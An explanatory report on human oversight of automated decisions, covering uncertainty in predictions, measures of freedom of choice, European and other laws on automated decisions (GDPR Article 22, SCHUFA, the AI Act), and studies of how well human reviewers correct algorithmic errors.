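1. Assess how much harm a refusal could cause.
2. Justify the rule's level of individualisation, meaning how much relevant information about the applicant it uses.
3. Show that the decision takes account of the remaining uncertainty, or explain that uncertainty in a useful way to the person who decides.

A more individualised prediction can be less reliable. Suppose the bank adds the baker's trade, her father's illness and her unbroken record of repayment to its search. Only seven past borrowers now match her, one of whom defaulted. The estimated risk is still about 14%, but it is far less certain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 16% with 140 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, but from less than 1% to about 58% with one default among seven.

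Cen and Raghavan call uncertainty "epistemic" if it comes from a lack of knowledge, which more records of similar borrowers could reduce. They call it "aleatoric" if no information available at the time could remove it. Even if the bank knew that exactly 14% of people like the baker default, it would not know whether she would, because that may depend on next year's flour prices or a broken oven. Their extreme example is confining a newborn for life because a rule predicts that the child will commit murder. Even if the rule used everything anyone knows about the baby, the decision would be unjustified, because too much of the child's life is unknowable.

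An institution can violate this right even when its decision is correct. If a judge sentenced people by tossing a coin, some of them would get the right sentence by luck, but the procedure would still be unacceptable. Conversely, a bank that took proper care might still refuse someone who would have repaid. The baker can never prove that she would have repaid a loan she didn't get, but she would only have to show that the bank had not taken enough care.

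Cen and Raghavan suggest a process for such complaints, modelled on American employment discrimination law. The applicant would first show that the bank had failed in one of its three duties. The bank could then defend itself by showing that a different decision would have required significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. The applicant could still win by proposing a better procedure that avoided those problems.

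Cen and Raghavan contrast this with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after consulting a risk score whose method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, reasoning partly that using gender made the score more accurate and that Loomis could have checked the information about himself. Cen and Raghavan reply that accuracy across many defendants did not show that the score was suitable for him, and that the court had placed an enormous burden of proof on Loomis. Under their proposal, the state would have had to justify using the score.

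The proposal includes no method for measuring harm and no standard for how much certainty a given harm requires. Under it, decision-makers should choose the less harmful outcome when they are too uncertain, but sometimes both outcomes are harmful. The baker may lose her business if the bank lends to her and she defaults, and someone else may suffer if a judge releases a dangerous defendant. The bank's defence of disproportionate harm to others allows for this conflict, but a court would have to resolve it case by case.

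Of the three accounts of freedom, the right helps non-domination most, because it makes the bank answer for how it uses its power. It also helps autonomy if the bank has to consider why she moved. It might not expand her options, because a careful bank could study her case and still refuse the loan.

### Can anyone measure choice?

Claims that a system leaves people with fewer choices would be easier to test if researchers could measure choice. The simplest way is to count options. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that anyone who accepts three plausible assumptions must rank sets of options by how many options they contain. The assumptions are that all sets with only one option offer equal freedom, that two options offer more freedom than either alone, and that adding the same new option to two sets never changes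 which of them offers more freedom.

The result is hard to accept, because counting ignores how different the options are. By this count, three almost identical van loans would give the baker more freedom than a choice between one loan and a government grant. The count also depends on how someone describes the options, since a loan of up to €10,000 could count as one option or 10,000. The Indian economist Amartya Sen objected that a choice among three terrible things would count as much as a choice among three excellent ones.

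Weighting options by their value deals with Sen's objection. The baker might value a loan at 6% interest at 8, a loan at 40% at 1, and a lease at 5, totalling 14. If the 6% loan disappeared, the total would fall to 6, while a simple count would fall only from three to two. But someone has to choose the values. If the baker chooses them, she could become freer by learning to want less, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin found unacceptable. A recommender that changed her tastes to suit its catalogue would also seem to make her freer. If an expert chooses them, the measure depends on the expert's idea of a good life.

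A third approach, from research on artificial agents, measures how much a person's actions affect what happens later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) call this quantity "empowerment" and define it as

*E* = the largest value, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(*A*; *S*)

*A* is the action and *S* is the state of the world some time later. I(*A*; *S*) is their mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. If each action reliably determines the state that follows, *E* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states a person can reach, so it is closely related to Ashby's variety.

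Suppose the baker can apply to any of four lenders, and the only states are having a van and not having one. If all four would refuse her, she has four options by a simple count but an empowerment of 0 bits, because nothing she does will get her a van. If one lender would accept her, her empowerment is 1 bit. If a lottery gave vans to some people whether or not they applied, either state could occur, but her empowerment would be 0 bits because her actions would make no difference.

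Empowerment therefore excludes options that don't change the outcome, but it also doesn't measure how good the outcomes are. A prisoner who can choose among eight identical cells has 3 bits of empowerment, the same as a graduate who can choose among eight careers. The result depends on which states the researcher distinguishes and how far ahead she looks. Researchers can calculate it for a simulated robot in a small maze, but not for a baker over ten years, because nobody can list all the states the baker might reach.

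If the bank gave her the loan but kept the power to recall it, none of the three measures would change unless the bank used that power. She would have the same options, value them just as much and have the same influence over her business. To detect domination, a researcher would have to read the loan contract and find out who could overrule the bank.

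## What do advocates of human oversight propose?

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person understand, stop, correct or reverse what an automated system does. Its advocates want such a person wherever software makes decisions about people, because those people are safer if someone can overrule the software. The proposals differ mainly in how much the overseer can change, and when.

### Where the overseer stands

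Suppose a ride-hailing company uses software to catch drivers who take detours to raise the fare. The software compares each trip with the shortest route and suspends drivers whose trips are much longer. It also flags an honest driver who went around a closed road.

The company could have an employee decide each case. She looks at the flag before anything happens to the driver, finds the closed road on a map and dismisses the accusation. Engineers call this arrangement a "human in the loop".

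With a "human on the loop", the software suspends drivers by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. She sees totals, not individual trips. If suspensions in one district jump from five a day to fifty, she may investigate and find the roadworks, but she is unlikely to notice a single driver's suspension.

Managers can also set the system's goals and limits before it runs. They might let it flag drivers but not suspend them, cap automatic suspensions at 24 hours, or exclude trips near roadworks. A limit only protects drivers in situations that someone foresaw, but it protects every driver in those situations without taking up anyone's time.

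Finally, the company or a court can hear appeals. The driver can then explain what happened, which none of the other arrangements guarantees. But he may already have lost several days' income, and drivers who don't appeal get no remedy.

An organisation can combine these arrangements, which work better if the people in them talk to each other. In the Robodebt scheme, the averaging rule stayed unchanged despite tribunal rulings. If the ride-hailing company's appeal staff report closed-road cases to the managers, the managers can change the rule for everyone.

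### Meaningful human control

A person can be in any of these positions without having much control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded such control before anyone had defined it precisely. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it, which they called tracking and tracing.

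A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Advocates give the example of an image program that learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well on new pictures, but it relied on the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking therefore depends on what a system would do in other circumstances as well as what it has done so far.

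The ride-hailing company wants to suspend drivers who cheat. The software would have suspended the driver if he had taken the long route to cheat, but it also suspends him when he takes it because the road is closed. It responds to the length of the trip, which is only a proxy for dishonesty, so it fails to track the company's reason for suspending drivers.

The company could fix this by adding data on road closures or by having someone ask the driver. It could also restrict the fraud check to districts without roadworks, so that the difficult case never arises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists.

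The tracing condition requires at least one designer or user of the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the company's engineer knows that the software cannot recognise closed roads, but assumes that the support staff check for them. The head of support accepts responsibility for suspensions but believes that the software is reliable. Neither meets both requirements, so the condition fails. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, calls situations in which no moral agent is responsible "responsibility gaps". The company could close this gap by teaching the head of support what the software misses.

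Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. When two aircraft are about to collide, pilots normally follow the collision-avoidance system because there is no time to deliberate. People can still control that system through its design, pilots' training and the rules for overriding it.

The conditions also do not specify whose reasons the system should track or whether those reasons must be good. If the company wanted to get rid of drivers who joined a union, and its software reliably found and suspended them, the system could meet both conditions. Meaningful human control makes somebody answerable for a decision, but it does not give the driver a say in it, for which he needs rights he can enforce.

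### Europe's ban on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU (2023), reads this right as a prohibition that organisations must obey even if nobody invokes it.

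The prohibition has three exceptions:

1. The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
2. EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights and interests.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under the second, the law that authorises the decision must provide suitable safeguards. Article 22 also sets stricter conditions for using sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

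Article 22 applies whether software learned the rule or officials wrote it. A European version of Robodebt would therefore have needed a law that authorised it, because welfare recipients had neither signed a contract nor consented.

Because the ban covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a company could have easily evaded it by paying someone to approve the system's recommendations without reviewing them. Regulators and courts have therefore asked whether the human involvement is real. After the Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026, National Law Review advised companies that a reviewer needs enough information to assess the case and the power to depart from the system's recommendation.

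Consent can also exist in name only. Playtech.ro's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026) points out that an employee may not feel free to refuse an employer's request. The same could be true of a borrower who has access to only one bank.

### When a score is itself the decision

Many organisations buy scores from another company and make their own decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sells banks an estimate of how likely each applicant is to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to show her the data behind her score and delete what was wrong. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the CJEU.

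If only the bank had made a decision, Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA. The CJEU therefore went through the article's three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The court interpreted this term broadly enough to include the calculation of a person's creditworthiness as a probability.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
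- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges were worried that the law would otherwise leave a gap, because SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation and the bank, which generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, could not have given her one. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court, which had doubts, to determine whether German law authorised the scoring under the second exception.

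This ruling fits the distinction between a correlation and a rule better than a formal test would. SCHUFA's score expressed a correlation, but it worked as a rule because bank staff nearly always followed it. The same score might not count as a decision at a bank whose staff often lent to people with low scores after looking at their accounts.

The court did not specify how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave. Another agency could try to avoid the ruling by showing that its customers treat scores differently.

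### What an organisation has to explain

People can contest a decision more effectively if they know how the organisation reached it. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian case tested what this means. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal made little sense to her.

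According to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the credit agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person it assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The judges suggested that the agency could tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

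The baker's case shows what such an explanation could look like. Suppose her bank uses the same formula as the pneumonia score to turn points into a probability. Her total is −1.82, which gives a 14% risk of default, and she needs a total below about −2.20 to fall under the bank's 10% cut-off. Each change of address in the past five years adds 0.2 points, so her two moves added 0.4. Without them, her total would have been −2.22 and her risk 9.8%, so the bank could tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had not moved.

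She could reply that she moved to look after her father. The bank need not accept this as a reason to lend, but if it had not explained its decision, she would not have known that her moves mattered.

Credit agencies often object that their methods are trade secrets. The court held that an agency must then show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against the customer's. National law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

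Some software may be too opaque for such an explanation. An article on the legal news site Mondaq describes draft guidance that the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026. The authority suggests that organisations may find it practically impossible to comply if they make these decisions with an opaque large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. According to the article, however, the laws on automated decisions generally don't require a perfect account of every computational step, and a company can still explain which data and policies it used and how it checked the model.

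### Oversight under the AI Act

The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, while the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems. Its Annex III lists uses that the law treats as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and the grading of students. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
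- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or a similar procedure.

The requirement is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for some police and border work. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses any high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

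The human oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act apply even where a person makes the final decision, so they cover many cases that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. But they govern how developers build a system, and give an applicant no right to have a person decide her case.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives the baker a right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most systems in Annex III, if they significantly affect her and she believes that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. If a loan officer had turned her down after seriously considering her score, she might have no claim under Article 22 but could still ask for this explanation.

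She will probably have to wait. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in June 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, and attributes the delay to late technical standards, guidance and national authorities. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to systems classed as high-risk under the chapter that contains those duties, so applicants may not be able to use it before December 2027 either.

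### Choosing how a feed works

The laws on significant decisions rarely cover recommendations, since a single video hardly affects anyone significantly. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small companies, to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some criteria matter more than others. Platforms that offer several ways to order a feed must also let users switch between them at any time, directly where the feed appears.

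Article 38 requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not profile users, meaning it does not automatically process their personal data to evaluate them. A chronological feed would be one example.

The design of the switch can determine whether an option to turn off profiling is useful. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of an unprofiled feed on Facebook and Instagram, because the apps kept returning them to the profiled one. Meta said it would appeal.

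Together, the two articles let people learn roughly how a feed works and leave the personalised version. Ashton and Franklin proposed that platforms let people correct what has been inferred about them, but neither article requires this.

### Britain, Australia and the United States

Britain had the same Article 22 as the EU until it passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there can now make fully automated decisions in many more circumstances, although the limits on sensitive data remain tight. The law now protects people mainly after the decision, by requiring organisations to tell them about it and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

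The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has proposed guidance on how employers should use this freedom. According to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), the regulator expects employers to be cautious about letting software make final hiring decisions and to test regularly for bias, including in monthly reviews.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies what personal information their programs use and what kinds of significant decisions those programs make or help to make. This rule covers ordinary software as well as AI. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) mentions spreadsheets with formulas as a possible example.

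The Australian duty extends to programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision, even if a person makes the decision. Another Mondaq article describes a borderline case from the regulator's consultation, in which a job site shows an engineering advertisement mainly to men because most engineers at the company are men. Because of this ranking, a qualified woman never sees the advertisement and loses the option to apply, although nobody has rejected her.

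Disclosure alone would have done little for the student who received a false Robodebt demand. She could have learned from a privacy policy that the agency compared her benefits with tax records, but the policy would not have cancelled the debt or given her a right to have someone look at her payslips.

Several American states have rules that take effect in 2027. California's rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They give people notice, access to information and, with some exceptions, a right to opt out. Colorado's and Connecticut's laws go further because they can cover a decision even after a genuine human review, if the software's output influenced it enough. Colorado's law excludes content moderation and some fraud prevention, so it might not help a driver suspended by software for suspected fraud.

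| Jurisdiction | Main approach | Can real human involvement take a decision outside the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (GDPR) | A ban with three exceptions | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Broad permission with safeguards | Yes |
| Australia | Disclosure in privacy policies | Only if the program no longer substantially informs the decision |
| California | Notice, access and a limited right to opt out | Yes, if the reviewer understands the output and can change the decision |
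| Colorado and Connecticut | Duties that depend on the software's influence | Not necessarily |

If a rule exempts decisions that a human reviews, companies have a reason to add a reviewer, but the cheapest reviewer is one who never disagrees with the software. A rule that applies based on how much the software influences the decision removes that incentive. However, it also covers careful decision-makers who use a score sensibly, and they have to do the same paperwork as everyone else.

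### Proposals to change European law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its version of Article 22 would have listed when automated decisions are allowed instead of banning them in principle. It would also have made clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Business groups welcomed this as a clarification. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, complained that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban.

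The member states seem to have rejected the amendment to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text left it out. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the planned changes to the GDPR but mentions none to the rules on automated decisions. The European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and negotiations will follow. Article 22 remains in force for now, and the Parliament could still revive the amendment.

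Other parts of the package could affect oversight even if Article 22 stays in place. The Council wants to make it easier for organisations to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests, which could include requests for personal data. Uber drivers used data requests to defend their rights as workers. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of news reports on the package, cites a European Trade Union Institute study concluding that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

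The EU is moving towards more human oversight in employment. Under its 2024 directive on platform work, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. The directive covers platforms such as Uber but not ordinary employers who use software to assign shifts or calculate bonuses.

The planned Quality Jobs Act may cover those employers too. The Commission consulted until 28 September 2026 on ideas for the law that included transparency about automated decisions and human control over them. According to Playtech.ro, the Commission still planned at the end of October to publish a proposal by the end of the year, so nobody yet knows which rights the law would contain.

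### Helbing's alternative

Most of these laws leave the bank or employer in control of the system and add a check on it. Dirk Helbing, who co-wrote the 2015 *Digital Manifesto*, wants to move more of the control to the people concerned. He argues that the complexity of a connected society grows faster than anyone's capacity to process data about it, so a central controller, with or without human supervision, will miss much of what matters locally. Stafford Beer drew a similar conclusion from Ashby's law.

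His first remedy is personal control over data. The manifesto proposes that companies automatically send a copy of the data they hold about each person to her personal data store, in a standard format. She would decide who could use the data, for what purpose and for how long. The baker could let a bank see her repayment record but not her old addresses.

This would give her more control than a right to complain afterwards, but withholding her data can itself reveal her risk. Suppose a bank has four equally large groups of applicants, with default risks of 4%, 8%, 12% and 16%. If nobody reveals their data, the bank treats everyone as a 10% risk, the average. The first two groups gain by revealing their data, which raises the average among the rest to 14%. The 12% group then gains by revealing its data too, and the bank can assume that anyone who still refuses has a risk of 16%. Everyone is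 free to keep their data private, but only the riskiest group does so, and it gains nothing.

A law could forbid banks from penalising people who withhold certain data. Personal control over data would therefore still need a regulator to enforce it.

Helbing's second remedy is local coordination. He and the engineer Stefan Lämmer designed traffic lights that respond to local traffic instead of following a timetable from a control centre. Each junction measures approaching traffic, uses information from neighbouring junctions to predict when more will arrive, and gives a green light to the direction where it will save the most waiting. A second rule prevents vehicles in any direction from waiting too long. In simulations of part of Dresden, the system reduced waiting times compared with the existing control scheme.

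The manifesto proposes that people coordinate in a similar way, using digital assistants and information filters they can adjust themselves. The traffic result shows that local rules can outperform a central plan. However, drivers at a junction mostly want the same thing, and each of them gets a green light within minutes. A university with 100 places and 300 applicants has to refuse 200, and someone would still have to decide which ones even with better coordination. Helbing's approach is therefore more promising for news feeds or energy use than for grades or welfare fraud.

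### Cost, delay and lost consistency

Human oversight is expensive. Suppose the ride-hailing company's software flags 10,000 drivers a week, 1,000 of them wrongly, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. Checking every flag would take 2,500 hours a week, or about 70 full-time employees. If the company reviewed only appeals, and 600 drivers appealed, it would need about four employees. But if only 400 of those appeals came from wrongly flagged drivers, the 600 wrongly flagged drivers who didn't appeal would remain suspended.

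Advocates reply that mistakes also cost money. If each wrongly suspended driver loses €300 in income, the errors cost drivers €300,000 a week. At €30 an hour, checking every flag would cost the company €75,000 a week. Full review would then be worthwhile overall if it caught at least a quarter of the errors, but the company has little reason to pay for it unless a law or court requires it. The company could also save money by setting better limits. If half the errors came from roadworks, excluding those trips would prevent 500 wrongful suspensions a week without extra staff.

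When decisions do little harm, review may cost more than it saves. This is one reason Article 22 covers only decisions with significant effects.

Delay is a serious objection to human oversight when waiting is dangerous. A bank has seconds to stop a suspicious card payment, and an insulin pump that waited for a doctor's approval would be useless at night. Even without an emergency, an applicant may prefer an answer in a minute to a careful one in three weeks.

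Organisations can often act quickly and review the decision soon afterwards. A bank can block the payment, message the customer and release the money when she confirms it. Organisations can also automate only the favourable decisions. If a bank's software approves 80 of 100 applicants at once and passes the other 20 to a loan officer, most people get a fast answer and the software refuses no one. This works less well where a favourable decision can also do harm, as it would have under the asthma rule.

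The third objection is that reviewers disagree with one another, as the immigration judges in Miami did, and so bring back the arbitrariness that a statistical rule removes. They may also overturn decisions that were right. Let *w* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *a* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *b* the share of correct decisions that they spoil. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

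*w* × *a* > (1 − *w*) × *b*

At the ride-hailing company, 10% of the software's decisions are wrong (*w* = 10%). If reviewers correct 60% of these errors, review does more harm than good once they also overturn more than about 6.7% of the correct decisions. More accurate software is harder for reviewers to improve on. If only 1% of its decisions were wrong and reviewers still corrected 60% of them, the limit would be about 0.6%.

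This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If suspending an honest driver is ten times as bad as leaving a dishonest one at work, reviewers of a system with a 10% error rate could wrongly overturn up to 67% of the correct suspensions and still do more good than harm. People who agree on how accurate reviewers are may therefore still disagree about oversight because they disagree about which mistakes matter more.

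Consistency is also less valuable when a rule is consistently wrong, as Robodebt's was for people with irregular incomes. Advocates want organisations to record why reviewers depart from a rule and to look for patterns in those records. Playtech.ro notes that ten similar complaints may point to a faulty rule, but a company that closes each complaint separately may never notice the fault. If the company corrects the rule, the next driver who meets a closed road gets the same treatment as the one who complained.

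## Does human oversight keep decisions open?

Human review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more wrong decisions than they introduce. Laws that require oversight generally assume that reviewers do this. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares this assumption with research on how people use algorithms and concludes that it is mostly false.

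Green examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, but adding a nominal reviewer is enough to comply. A right to request a review afterwards helps only people who know about it and are able to wait. Other documents let officials depart from the software's advice, but Green cites evidence that people are bad at recognising which advice is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. The strictest documents demand "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the system. Green objects that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.

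Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm, because it makes a bad system look safe. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin court allowed judges to use a risk score on the understanding that they could overrule it. If a reviewer misses an error, she may get the blame instead of the managers who chose the system. Green thinks an agency that trusts an algorithm only if staff regularly overrule it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. He proposes "institutional oversight" instead, which would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that its staff can oversee it. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

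Others drew milder conclusions from similar evidence. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) recommended human monitors only where they have proved effective for the use in question. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* points out that people have successfully taken over from self-driving cars in dangerous situations, and calls for tests of oversight. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. One could also object that an agency often has to choose between an imperfect reviewer and none. Green's evidence would then matter less than whether the reviewer does better than the software alone.

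### Hotline workers and bail judges

Green acknowledged one study in which staff did correct many errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016 a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. It marked calls for mandatory investigation if they had the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override this.

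The county later discovered that a fault had put wrong data into some of the scores. Using data on 11,802 calls, De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the score on the worker's screen with the score that correct data would have produced.

Hotline workers investigated 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the others, so the hotline workers had evidently noticed a real difference between the two groups.

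This is good evidence that trained staff can catch some errors in real work. But the workers still investigated most of the mislabeled calls, and the study could test only one type of error, in which the program received wrong data. It does not show whether workers notice when the data are right but the family is an exception to the pattern.

Bail judges did much worse in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and judges often overrode it. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges would not look worse just for releasing more people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or commit a new offence. If only 12 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rated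 lowest-risk would have done so, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, Angelova and colleagues used the records of more lenient judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

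The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They had about the same experience and politics as their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges gave more weight to race and other demographic characteristics. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

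The results from the hotline and the courts are compatible. Hotline workers could look up the correct records when a score was faulty. Judges had to improve on an algorithm that was working normally, and only a few of them knew enough to do that.

### What newer experiments found

Both studies concern older software that produces a score. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with similar systems. It measured differences by Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

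Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was better to begin with. In one experiment, people alone identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the same researchers tested fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI. This is awkward for oversight, because institutions tend to adopt software for tasks it does better than their staff.

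In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covered 420 papers and found almost the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The exact figures also deserve some caution because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

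People and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, but it suggests that a reviewer may help more by phoning an applicant than by repeating the software's calculation.

A program can improve doctors' average accuracy even when their oversight of it is weak. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a program that gave its answer and cited medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, the paper's counts imply that the program was right in about 87.5% of the same cases, so the doctors would have scored higher by always agreeing with it.

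How often the doctors resisted wrong advice depended on the sources the program cited. When a doctor had the right answer and the program gave a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. This is a large drop, although the number of cases is small.

Other medical results vary. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. AI advice moved their estimates across an important 25% threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of these changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting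 estimates worse.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports much less harm. Pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But errors can be hard for a reviewer to catch even when they are rare. The AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the harm occurred in about a tenth of the cases where it could have.

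Bias is harder still to notice, because each biased recommendation may look reasonable on its own. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI recommendations. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), people chose candidates of different races at equal rates without AI, but followed a racially biased AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions without eliminating it. Changing the software therefore helped applicants more than having a professional check its recommendations.

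### Accuracy and exceptions

Most of these experiments test whether a person makes decisions more accurate. Leaving room for exceptions is a separate matter, and a high override rate can be misleading evidence of it. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and three people each review the same files.

| What the reviewer does | Refusals reversed | Wrongly refused people who get a loan | Wrong decisions that remain |
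|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms every refusal | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reverses 100 refusals at random | 100 | 10 | 180 |
| Checks the records and reverses 100 refusals | 100 | 60 | 80 |

The random reviewer and the careful one make the same number of exceptions, but the random one nearly doubles the number of errors. Green describes official guidance under which a decision counts as solely automated if staff agree with the software too often. Both reviewers disagree often enough to pass that test. Many of the bail judges resembled the random reviewer because they had real discretion but used it for the wrong defendants.

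A person can also improve accuracy while making exceptions less likely. Chanda's doctors gave better answers on average with the program, but they often abandoned their own correct answers when its citations looked convincing. A hospital that judged the program by average accuracy alone would miss this loss.

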